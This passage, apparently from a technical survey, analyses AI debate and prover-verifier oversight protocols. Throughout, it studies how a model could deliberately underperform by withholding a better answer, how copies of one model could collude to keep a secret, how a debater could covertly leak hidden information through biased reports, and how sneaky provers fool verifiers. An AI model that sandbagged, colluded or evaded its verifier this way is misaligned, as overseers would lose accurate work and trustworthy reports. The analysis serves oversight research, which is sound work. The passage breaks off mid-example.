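bits. Most of them tell the verifier which gate B disputes, and the last three give A's values for that gate and its two inputs. A trillion gates would need only 43 bits. This makes the verifier's work remarkably cheap, but the guarantee is again that an honest prover can force the correct outcome. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and leaves open whether the saving survives without them or when the protocol includes questions about human values.

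Both versions depend on an honest opponent to catch false claims. Suppose B notices the bad clause in the contract and points to a good one instead. The verifier checks the good clause, finds nothing wrong and accepts A's false claim. Withholding by a single prover could only deprive the developer of a good answer, but in a debate it can also get a false one accepted. B does have a reason to point out the bad clause, since it loses the debate if it doesn't.

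### The theorem for debate with a witness

Many tasks require the model to find a solution as well as check one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to these tasks by having A first propose a solution, the witness $w$. A and B then debate whether $w$ passes a checking procedure $M$, using cross-examination as before.

Under their theorem, if $M$ takes $T$ steps and its judgements do not vary, the debaters' work grows in proportion to $T$, while the verifier's work grows only with $\log T$. The verifier also asks people only a constant number of questions. A true claim always wins if A is honest, and a false one always loses if B is honest.

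The completeness proof begins with the observation that, if the claim is true, "an honest prover A can output a valid witness". In the theorem, the honest prover receives this witness as an input, so the time limit does not include finding it. A trained model might fail to find a witness, or might find one and withhold it. When there are several valid witnesses, the proof allows the honest prover to choose any of them.

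For the speed-up task, let the claim be that a program has a correct rewrite at least 3 times as fast. The checking procedure $M$ runs the test suite and the timer. The 4x and 10x rewrites are both valid witnesses, and A satisfies the theorem by submitting either. If A submits the 4x rewrite, B has no wrong step to point to. B also has no turn in which to submit the 10x rewrite, which would only confirm A's claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that, in practice, people can trust A's output as long as B finds no flaw. They could trust this 4x rewrite to be correct, but it would be less than half as fast as the best one available.

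Changing the claim to "at least 10 times as fast" would force A to hand over the 10x rewrite or lose, but the developer would have to know that 10x was possible. The developer could raise the target step by step until A failed, but A's failure would be its only evidence that no faster rewrite existed. B would have no incentive to help, because its score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier accepts A's claim. Even if B also knew the 10x rewrite, it would get the maximum score by keeping it secret.

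### Two models that both propose answers

The 2018 format avoids this problem because both debaters propose answers. Suppose each debater can write both rewrites but submits only one. The debater with the faster rewrite gains 1 point, the other loses 1, and a tie scores 0. In each cell below, A's score comes first.

| | B offers 10x | B offers 4x |
|---|---|---|
| **A offers 10x** | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |
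| **A offers 4x** | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A scores 1 point more by offering 10x than by offering 4x, and the same is true of B. Offering 10x is therefore strictly dominant, and the only equilibrium is for both debaters to offer it. Joint withholding is not an equilibrium because if both offer 4x, either could win by switching to 10x.

Playing many rounds would not help the debaters cooperate. In many repeated games, players keep to a deal because it leaves them all better off and they can punish anyone who breaks it. Debate is zero-sum, so the debaters have no joint gain to share, and Irving and colleagues note that a long series of debates has the same optimal play as a single one.

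A timer already gives a single model a reason to offer 10x. Debate extends this incentive to tasks with no timer, because the judge only has to say which of two answers is better. Debate also discourages false claims of ignorance. In the holiday example, Alice could claim that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, and Bob could win by showing that one has an advantage that nothing about the other offsets.

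Some experimental evidence supports this. Zhang and colleagues review studies that compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single consultant who must defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. In consultancies between people, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence, which is close to withholding it. An opponent can reveal that evidence. However, the debaters in these studies argued for opposing answers, so when one defended a wrong answer, the other could be assigned the right one.

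### When both debaters hold back

The table has a weakness on its diagonal, where both debaters score 0 whether they both do their best or both withhold. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that A and B offer the 10x rewrite, and suppose they choose independently. A's expected score is then

$$p_A(1-p_B) - (1-p_A)\,p_B = p_A - p_B .$$

Two debaters that always offer a 10x speed-up have an average score of 0, and so do two that never offer one, so the average does not distinguish debaters that are both trying from debaters that are both withholding. As with a single model, recording the speed-ups as well would still not show whether the debaters are withholding a 10x speed-up or are unable to find one.

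The formula also implies that A gains by raising $p_A$, whatever B does. But on-policy training can reinforce only what the models produce. If each debater offers the 10x rewrite in 1% of debates, it will appear about 200 times in 10,000 debates and nearly always win, so training will make it more common. If each offers it once in a million debates, there is only about a 2% chance that it will appear at all in those 10,000. Competition can therefore train away a weak tendency to stop at 4x, but it may never affect a model that reliably avoids the better answer.

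Irving and colleagues acknowledged that they knew of no theory explaining why self-play, in which a model trains against itself, should settle at optimal play. They also described a possible cycle in which both models become honest and forget how to point out lies, so that one can win by lying again.

Copies of one model may also share a reason to withhold. Suppose a model would rather keep the technique behind the 10x rewrite secret, and that its disclosure by either debater costs each of them $c$ points' worth of what they care about. Subtracting this from the scores gives a different game:

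| | B offers 10x | B offers 4x |
|---|---|---|
| **A offers 10x** | −c, −c | 1−c, −1−c |
| **A offers 4x** | −1−c, 1−c | 0, 0 |

If $c$ is less than 1, offering 10x is still dominant. If $c$ is greater than 1, joint withholding becomes an equilibrium, because a debater that offers 10x alone gains 1 point but loses more than that. Both debaters offering 10x is also an equilibrium, since a debater that expects the secret to be revealed anyway does better to avoid losing the debate. Both prefer joint withholding, but each will withhold only if it expects the other to.

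Two unrelated models might struggle to coordinate in this way, but copies with the same weights have good reason to expect the same choice from each other, even without secret messages. If they are certain to choose alike, only the two cells on the diagonal matter, and any $c > 0$ favours withholding. This does not show that current models have such a motive.

Irving and colleagues worried about collusion. They considered rewarding both debaters for behaving honestly, but this would make the game non-zero-sum, and the debaters could then agree on consistent lies. They also imagined a debater hacking the system so that both sides win forever. Keeping the scores zero-sum guards against the first danger, but it doesn't remove a shared interest that lies outside the scores, as in the second table.

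Using two different models would make a shared motive less likely, but debate relies on the debaters having equal ability, which two different models may lack. "AI safety via debate" points out that a debater much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies that the opponent can't refute. The stronger debater can also win without doing its best. If A can write a 10x rewrite and B can manage only 4x, A wins with a 5x rewrite and scores the same point as it would with 10x. Self-play keeps the debaters evenly matched, but they are copies of the same model and may share a motive.

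One partial remedy is to score the margin of victory. A would then earn 6 points for beating 4x with 10x, and only 1 for beating it with 5x. Irving and colleagues discuss similar graded scores as a way to discourage a losing debater from gambling wildly. The judge would need a reliable scale, though, and two debaters that both offered 4x would still score 0.

"AI safety via debate" also suggests letting each debater see the other's internal activity from earlier turns, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily to refute. B might also notice that A had thought of a faster rewrite. This would be useful if B were trying to win, but a copy of A that was trying to keep the same secret would have no reason to mention it.

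### Choosing among valid arguments

Holland and colleagues study how a debater can use its freedom to choose among correct claims, even against an honest opponent. For example, a debater that has to show a bridge is unsafe might also want the judge to conclude that poor maintenance caused the damage. It can choose evidence that supports both conclusions.

They work this out for the debate protocol with uncertain judgements. At each step A estimates a probability $\bar p$ by sampling. To pass on a hidden fact $Q$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$, A reports

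$$\hat p = \bar p + \Delta Q$$

The bias has size $\Delta$, and the biased values are cut off at 0 and 1. An honest B challenges any report that differs from its own estimate by at least $1/(2d)$, where $d$ is about $150K$. Holland and colleagues show that if $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, A's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation itself outputs "yes".

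Meanwhile, the small biases add up. Over $T$ steps, under their assumptions, the debate discloses information about $Q$ at least in proportion to

$$h \cdot \min\{1,\ \Delta^2 T\},$$

where $h$ is the initial uncertainty about $Q$, measured in bits. With $K = 1$, the bias can be almost 1/2,400, and $\Delta^2 T$ reaches 1 after roughly 6 million steps. Doubling the bias cuts the number of steps needed to a quarter. But if A makes the bias too large, B catches it and A loses. This is the trade-off between task success and disclosure.

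As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues also let B challenge the average bias over the last $W$ steps. A debater with a persistent bias of at least $1/(d\sqrt{W})$ then wins with probability at most 1/150, while an unbiased debater with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5. For this bound to cover biases below $1/(16d)$, $W$ must exceed 256, and longer windows mean more work for the verifier.

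Their paper is about debaters that reveal too much, but the same freedom also lets a debater reveal too little. In another of their examples, a program searches a list for any marked entry. If both halves of the list contain marked entries, the program could favour one half, or even ignore the other, and still always return a correct answer. The window check would not help against such withholding, because it compares A's reports with human answers to the same questions, and a missing answer leaves nothing to compare.

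Competition limits a debater's choice when one answer is visibly better. A debater that prefers to submit the rewrite with a 4x speedup will lose to a rival that submits the one with a 10x speedup. But if two rewrites are equally fast, the debater can choose either for its own reasons without hurting its chances of winning.

### Winning without handing over the answer

A model might try to earn credit for a 10x rewrite without revealing the program. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) examines a similar problem with confidential data. For example, a company may want to prove that a new drug passes certain tests without disclosing the molecule's structure.

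In doubly-efficient debate, A announces the witness at the start, so both B and the verifier see it. Chiesa and colleagues consider this natural when the witness is a solution that the verifier should learn. They also prove that, in general, no other protocol can keep the witness secret, even in the weak sense of *witness hiding*, where the verifier may learn something about the witness but can't recover a valid one.

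In the drug version of the argument, a table has a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test. The results are random, and the only way to obtain one is to submit the molecule's structure. The prover claims that some molecule passes every test. A cheating prover could pick a molecule at random and behave just as an honest prover would if that molecule had passed. If the verifier doesn't test that molecule, it sees the same messages and test results in both cases, so it can't accept the honest prover and reject the cheat. The verifier therefore has to test the molecule, which requires knowing its structure.

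A second debater doesn't change this, because the verifier could carry out the honest opponent's part itself. If both debaters know the witness, secrecy is even harder to guarantee because, as Chiesa and colleagues observe, either one may be dishonest and send it to the verifier. A developer who wants the 10x rewrite would welcome this, but nothing in the protocol forces either debater to do so.

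Where the impossibility result applies, a model can't reliably get its claim accepted while keeping the witness hidden. This is useful to a developer, but a model can still keep the 10x rewrite secret by submitting the 4x rewrite and never claiming to have the other.

Chiesa and colleagues also give a way around their own result. If whoever supplies the test results signs each one cryptographically, a prover can show that it holds a witness with valid signed results without revealing the witness or the results. This works with a single prover, so soundness requires a trustworthy signer instead of an honest opponent. With signed timings, a model could prove to the developer that it had a 10x rewrite without handing it over. However, the signer sees everything it is asked to test, so a developer who ran the timing service would already have the rewrite.

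## Prover-estimator debate

In the debate over how many primes lie below 100, Bob wins against a false total because he can tell which half of the range Alice has miscounted. On harder questions, he may know that her conclusion is wrong but not know which step to attack. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). Prover-estimator debate lets Bob answer such an argument without finding the flaw, but it requires more of a truthful Alice, who needs an argument that holds up despite some doubt about its parts.

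### Flaws that neither side can find

For example, suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, is prime. She picks a number X and makes two subclaims, that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and that it has none above X. Bob can quickly test that RSA-2048 isn't prime, so he knows that at least one subclaim is false. But if he could always say which, he could keep narrowing the range until he had a factor. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. If Bob guesses, the debate almost always ends at a small range with no factor in it, and the judge finds nothing wrong.

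Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge in practice, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They worried more about physics questions, which they had people debate before human judges. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. The debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater argues that it supports the wrong answer, then repeats the process. Eventually the debater has enough false subclaims to support the wrong answer, without knowing which ones are false.

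Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments could also be long, with many steps that all had to hold, and that the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking one step at random misses the flaw 99.9% of the time. A judge will either accept some false claims by trusting long arguments or reject some true ones by distrusting them.

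### How the protocol works

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument, which may be far too long. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the argument short and change Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still splits claims into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true:

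1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and a rule agreed in advance turns the marks into a verdict on the current claim.
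4. Alice gains if the verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and the debate moves on to it. After $d$ splits, a person judges the remaining claim.

Let $p_k$ be Bob's probability for the current claim when $k$ splits remain, and $m_k$ the verdict, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Let $a_k$ be 1 if Alice says "too low", −1 if she says "too high" and 0 if she says "about right". Her reward for the round is

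$$\rho^{-k}\, a_k\,(m_k - p_k),$$

where $\rho$ is a number greater than 1, explained below. In the last round, $k$ is 0 and the person's judgement replaces $m_k$. Alice also receives $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. Bob's score is minus hers.

The rewards grow as the debate approaches the human judgement. If Bob lies early on, he must eventually contradict himself or disagree with the human judge, and Alice's reward for catching him then exceeds her earlier losses.

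An obfuscated argument now gains Alice very little. Suppose she splits a false claim into nine subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 1/9 chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's probability is off by only 1/9. If she does this again, the error shrinks to 1/81.

### Provability and stability

The guarantee for true claims has two conditions. The first is that the argument is $\mathcal{A}$-provable, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of strategies that the prover might use, such as all models of a certain size. An argument is $\mathcal{A}$-provable if a single strategy in $\mathcal{A}$ answers the main question and every subclaim correctly, though the theorem allows exceptions on a small fraction $\gamma$ of questions. For example, the claim that 8,633 has no factor between 2 and 50 can be split into subclaims about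 smaller ranges. Any laptop can check each range, so this argument is provable for almost any $\mathcal{A}$. The same kind of argument about RSA-2048 isn't $\mathcal{A}$-provable if no strategy in $\mathcal{A}$ can factor the number.

The second condition is $\rho$-stability, which limits how much small doubts about the subclaims can add up. Let $z$ be the correct true-or-false marks, $M$ the agreed rule, and $z'$ a random set of marks drawn from Bob's probabilities. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$,

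$$\Pr[z'_i \neq z_i] \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Pr[M(z') \neq M(z)] \le \rho\,\varepsilon .$$

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of nine papers are judged to support it. If all nine are, at least five of those judgments must change to reverse the verdict, and $\rho$ is 9/5, or 1.8. If only six papers support the claim, two changes are enough and $\rho$ is 3. If five do, one change is enough and $\rho$ is 5. A chain of nine steps that must all hold is the most fragile, with $\rho = 9$. By saying that exactly one step is wrong, Bob can give each step only a 1/9 chance of being wrong and still be certain that the chain fails.

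The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the 2025 definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun fixed the error and became co-authors. The 2025 definition limited the errors in Bob's probability for each subclaim given the earlier ones, and required $\rho$ to be less than 1. The new definition limits the error in his overall probability for each subclaim. Under this definition, $\rho$ is at least 1 whenever the subclaims matter at all, because Bob can always say that several of them fail together with probability $\varepsilon$. Errors can therefore grow at each level of the debate, and the faster they can grow, the smaller the reward the theorem guarantees to an honest Alice.

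### The two theorems

Write $V(A,B)$ for Alice's expected payoff. With $\eta$ a small error that the developer can choose, the soundness theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is

$$\forall A \in \mathcal{A}\ \ \exists B:\quad V(A,B) \ \le\ \frac{\Pr[A \text{ answers correctly}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta ,$$

where the payoff is an average over questions. The completeness theorem is

$$\exists A \in \mathcal{A}\ \ \forall B:\quad V(A,B) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

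on all but a fraction $2\gamma$ of questions, provided that the argument is both $\mathcal{A}$-provable and $\rho$-stable on all but a fraction $\gamma$.

Soundness needs neither condition, so Alice can't gain by defending a false answer with a fragile or obscure argument. It does need a good Bob, whom the proof builds by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Nobody could run this procedure, since each correction requires the true answers, but it shows that a suitable Bob exists and needs only moderately more computing power than Alice. His size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small.

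As in the 2018 proposal, Bob must also be about as capable as Alice. Irving says in the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) that Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar Bob who can see her thoughts or her context.

Completeness requires Alice to have a stable argument and use it. If the only argument she can find for a true claim is fragile, Bob can defeat it by spreading doubt over its parts, and the protocol in effect rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and Irving defend this as erring towards safety, since stability is required "for usefulness, but not for safety". That is a reasonable choice for an oversight protocol, but it could mean rejecting many true claims, such as mathematical results whose proofs are chains in which every step must hold, as most proofs are. The 2025 paper suggests having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean,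 a language for computer-checked proofs, and reserving prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

One way to get stability is to collect many independent pieces of evidence and take a vote. Safety then depends on the assumption that the evidence is independent, which the protocol doesn't check. Nine papers that all rely on the same faulty dataset would look stable and could all be wrong.

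Barnes, commenting on the same post, called the technical work impressive but did not think it solved her original examples. She had always regarded obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem, since a judge could get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She also doubted that models can find a compact, stable argument for everything they know. Her counterexample was unsupervised translation, where a model that learned a language only from raw text might know what a sentence means without having any argument a person could follow. Irving agreed and hoped for more experiments with people.

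### An Alice who keeps the stable argument back

Suppose a claim is true and Alice has two correct arguments for it, a vote of nine unanimous papers and a chain of nine steps. She could offer the vote but offers the chain. The protocol is set to $\rho = 2$, which the vote satisfies and the chain doesn't. To keep the sums short, let $d$ be 1, so that a person judges one of the nine subclaims after a single split. In both cases Alice truthfully says that the answer is yes and that Bob's probability is too low. Her payoffs against four possible Bobs are:

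| What Bob does | Alice offers the vote | Alice offers the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the claim and every subclaim | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rejects the claim, then accepts every subclaim | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rejects the claim and spreads matching doubt | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Accepts the claim, then spreads doubt | 0.31 | −0.14 |

In the last row, Alice gets 1/4 at the start and loses 1/2 when Bob's doubts overturn the claim. At the end she picks a subclaim, and the person judges it true. With the vote, Bob has to give each paper a 5/9 chance of being wrong, so she wins back 5/9. With the chain, he only has to give each step a 1/9 chance of being wrong. Alice never earns less than 0.25 with the vote, the guaranteed $1/\rho^{d+1}$.

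Alice can hold back more cautiously by giving the correct answer and then saying "about right" in every round. She can't lose anything this way, because only the starting reward remains. If Bob's first probability for her answer is $p$, she expects $p/\rho^{d+1}$. From the completeness proof, an Alice who defends her answer with a stable argument earns at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + (1-p)\left(\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d}} - \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}\right),$$

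so holding back costs her at least $(1-p)/\rho^{\,d}$.

The proof only needs $\rho > 1$, so it allows $\rho = 2$ and $d = 3$, which give an honest lower bound of 1/16. If Bob is sure that Alice is right, she gets 1/16 by saying nothing, the same as an honest Alice gets against an honest Bob. If he gives her answer a probability of 1/2, she gets 1/32 by saying nothing and at least 3/32 by making the stable argument. If he is sure that she's wrong, she gets nothing by staying silent and at least 1/8 by making the argument.

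Bob prefers the last of these cases. Once he learns that Alice never challenges him, he can reject every answer she gives without penalty, reducing her payoff to zero. An honest Alice gets at least 1/16 whatever he does. The protocol therefore gives a capable Alice a reason to offer the stable argument, which a sound verifier alone would not.

The incentive is small, though. The starting reward is at most 1/16, while Alice can gain or lose up to 1 point in the last round. If a noisy judge made the payoffs of individual debates vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, it would take about 256 debates for a difference of 1/16 to reach two standard errors. Multiplying all the rewards by 16 wouldn't help, since the noise would grow by the same factor. The margin also shrinks quickly in deeper debates, to 1/4,096 with $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful training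 signal takes on the order of $\rho^d$ debates, or 1,024 here. That is still far fewer than the roughly 59,000 needed in ordinary recursive debate with nine subclaims per round if Bob picks subclaims at random.

As in doubly-efficient debate, Alice earns the margin only for correctly answering the question asked, so she could defend "at least 3 times as fast" with her 4x rewrite and earn the same 1/16 as with the 10x one.

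### A version in which fragile arguments lose outright

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a protocol with a much larger penalty for withholding a stable argument. Alice both lists the subclaims and states whether each is true. Bob then works out how sensitive her argument is, and if its $\rho$ exceeds the agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with more weight on those that matter most, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the end, Alice wins if a person agrees with her answer to the remaining claim.

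Bob can now choose at random instead of judging whether anything is true. Suppose Alice falsely claims that most papers in a large field support her, and says that two thirds do. Since at most half actually do, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks at random from the two thirds, he has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a misdescribed one. In general, a false answer loses with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho = 2$ and $d = 3$ this is 1/8 per debate, so 35 debates would expose a false answer with 99% probability.

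An honest Alice always wins with a stable argument such as the vote and always loses with the nine-step chain, so the difference between them is now the whole prize. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, and the guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that can only question human judges, without knowing how they reach their answers, needs on the order of $\rho^d$ questions when the pieces of evidence are all different. Better rules therefore could not remove the need for so many questions when checking fragile arguments.

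The completeness theorem still assumes that an honest Alice can work out the stable argument. When Alice loses because her argument was too sensitive, the developer doesn't learn whether she had a better one.

### What training would have to find

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that if a stable argument earns at least 1/16 and the alternatives earn less against a good Bob, an Alice trained to maximise her payoff will end up using the stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving conclude that "at equilibrium Alice should always tell the truth". This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. To approximate it, the 2025 paper recommends several training updates to Bob for each update to Alice, so that she faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

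The argument assumes that training finds nearly optimal strategies. If each debater's payoff is less than $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ below the best possible, Alice is wrong on less than a fraction $5\varepsilon$ of the questions. To guarantee an error rate below 5% with $\rho = 2$ and $d = 3$, the shortfall must be less than 0.000625 points. With a shortfall of 1/32, the bound would not rule out Alice being wrong every time.

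Brown-Cohen and colleagues also propose using Alice's average payoff to tell whether training has worked. If she averages 0.05 and $\eta$ is 0.001, the soundness theorem implies that she answers at least 78% of questions correctly. This check is useful as long as Bob is as good as the theorem assumes, since a weak Bob would let her earn the same amount with false answers. A low payoff is harder to interpret because it could mean that no stable argument exists, that Alice can't find one, or that she has one and isn't using it.

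In the last case, on-policy training can correct the prover only if she sometimes tries the stable argument. The theorems compare the payoffs of strategies but do not specify how training gets from one to another. For this reason, UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists exploration guarantees as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments.

The one training experiment so far didn't get far enough to test this. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to debate questions about long reading passages. They trained Bob to give accurate probabilities and updated him five times as often as Alice. Alice's behaviour barely changed, her average reward stayed negative or near zero, and Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%. Guan and Hou attribute these results to a mismatch between the protocol's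 incentives and the way models learn, and say that scale is not the only problem. Their transcripts suggest a simpler explanation, that the models couldn't argue coherently, because the subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. If Alice couldn't write a coherent argument, she can't have been withholding a stable one. Guan and Hou also say that their results do not refute the theory.

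## Prover-verifier games with language models

In interactive proofs and debate, theorists write the verifier's rules in advance, but for many tasks nobody knows what the rules should be. A teacher, for example, can often see that a pupil's solution is wrong but could not write down a general procedure for finding mistakes. In a prover-verifier game, researchers try to learn the rules by training a verifier alongside a prover that tries to persuade it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with small neural networks.

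### Why the verifier has to commit first

In one prover-verifier game, the verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover tries to get it to answer "yes" whether or not that is correct. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

In one experiment by Anil and colleagues, a verifier had to decide whether a 10-by-10 image contained a blue plus sign. It could look at only part of the image and relied on the prover to tell it where to look. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the location of the most convincing patch. To test the verifier, the researchers stopped training it and kept training the prover to fool it. In the best of four runs, the prover never succeeded. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover was fooled every time.

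The game's equilibria depend on the order in which the players choose their strategies. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits to a strategy before it sees the question and before the prover responds, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols, provided that at least one such protocol exists. A verifier with a worse protocol could always gain by switching to a complete and sound one, because the prover would respond with real evidence.

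If both players choose their strategies simultaneously, a good protocol is still an equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the verifier ignores the prover. The prover then gains nothing by sending accurate locations, and as long as it sends noise, the verifier has no reason to use what it receives.

When the prover commits first, it can do better by withholding evidence. Suppose half the images contain a blue plus, and the prover's penalty for each image is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If the prover always reveals where the plus is, the verifier learns to recognise the images without one and gives them $p = 0$, so the prover's average penalty is infinite. If the prover sends only noise, the verifier's best answer is $p = 1/2$ every time, and the penalty is 1. Noise is better for the prover here because of the logarithm. With a penalty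 of $1-p$, both strategies would give an average penalty of 1/2.

If the verifier commits to its strategy first, it can answer "yes" only when given evidence, so a prover rewarded for a "yes" has to supply some. The theorem assumes that the prover has this incentive and finds the best response. Best responses take a lot of computation to find in practice, so Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in turn and looked for an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. For the image task, they first trained the prover to solve the problem on its own, so that its early messages would be useful to the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extends the theorem to approximate equilibria, which are probably the best that training can reach.

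### A helpful role and a sneaky role

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, adapted the game to language models in 2024. A prover solved grade-school problems and a smaller verifier scored its solutions, with both models drawn from the GPT-4 family. The prover's prompt assigned it either a helpful role, in which it tried to convince the verifier with correct solutions, or a sneaky role, in which it tried to convince the verifier with incorrect ones.

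For each problem, let $v_h$ be the verifier's score for the helpful solution, between 0 and 1, and let $c_h$ be 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. Let $v_s$ and $c_s$ be the same for the sneaky solution. The verifier's loss is

$$L_V = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(v_h, c_h)\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(v_s, c_s)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is zero when the score matches the truth and positive otherwise. The prover's reward is

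$$R_P = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(v_h, c_h)\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(v_s, 1-c_s)\big].$$

The second input to $r$ is 1 when the solution fits the role, meaning that it is correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky one. The theory places two conditions on $r$:

$$r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,0) \ \text{ for all } v_1, v_2, \qquad r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,1) \ \text{ whenever } v_1 > v_2 .$$

A solution that fits the prover's role always receives a higher reward than one that doesn't, regardless of how convincing either is. Among solutions that fit the role, more convincing ones receive higher rewards.

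Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard dataset and gave half of the training problems to each model. Training then went in rounds:

1. The verifier starts from its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover also starts from its original weights. It receives a random role for each problem and learns by reinforcement learning against the new verifier.
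3. The new prover's solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

The reward that worked best breaks the rule that fitting the role always comes first. If the verifier scores a solution below the average for that problem and role, the solution earns −1, whether or not it fits the role. If the score is above average, a solution that fits the role earns the difference between its score and the average, and one that doesn't fit loses that amount. A reward that followed the theory more closely gave worse results. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this reward led the two roles to develop different styles, which the verifier could recognise without checking the mathematics.

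### Accuracy, robustness and human checking

As a baseline, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the final answer right. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Training with the verifier kept the solutions readable but made the prover less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee put the accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the baseline.

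To measure legibility, 75 contractors had 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and made 15,983 judgements. They became slower and less accurate as the baseline's training went on. With the helpful prover, they became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, and more of them were correct. The study left out about a third of the problems in each round because their sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, so it does not cover the easiest and hardest problems. Some evidence also suggests that the sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, but it comes from a pilot with ten contractors that Kirchner and colleagues say had design flaws.

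The verifier became harder to fool as well. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack it, using three rewards. Against a verifier one hundredth the size of the prover (measured by pretraining compute), no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the initial round. A verifier one thousandth the size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

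### Where the helpful prover's correctness comes from

The theorem of Kirchner and colleagues uses their completeness condition, under which one helpful prover solves every problem and gets full marks from the verifier. Their soundness condition is

$$\forall s \in \mathcal{H}\ \ \forall x:\quad \mathrm{correct}(x, s(x)) = 0 \ \Rightarrow\ v(x, s(x)) = 0$$

Soundness must hold against every prover in the model class $\mathcal{H}$, which could be all models of a certain size and architecture. This is weaker than soundness in a classical interactive proof, but it is enough for a developer who only needs answers from models in that class.

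The theorem states that a verifier and its helpful prover have both properties exactly when they belong to an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first. It assumes that every problem has a correct solution and that $\mathcal{H}$ contains every possible way of assigning solutions to problems, so a perfect helpful prover is always available. A real language model may be unable to solve some problems, and Kirchner and colleagues note that their experiment doesn't match this assumption.

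In the experiment, a program checks the helpful prover's final answers against an answer key, and reinforcement learning makes rewarded solutions more likely. The verifier is trained with the same key. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover based only on the verifier's score. In the early rounds, the prover learned to convince the verifier with wrong answers, and its accuracy fell below 20%. The verifier's approval therefore can't replace the answer key until the verifier is robust.

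The method needs training problems with known answers, which limits its usefulness because developers most need help with questions whose answers aren't known. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a prover trained on many kinds of problems with known answers would also write legible solutions to other problems, but they tested only one dataset.

### A helpful prover that holds back

Suppose a model can solve 80 problems out of 100, but in the helpful role it solves only 60 and gives wrong answers to the rest. Suppose also that the verifier scores every correct solution 1 and every incorrect one 0. A simple reward that meets both conditions pays $v$ for a correct solution and −2 for an incorrect one. The results are:

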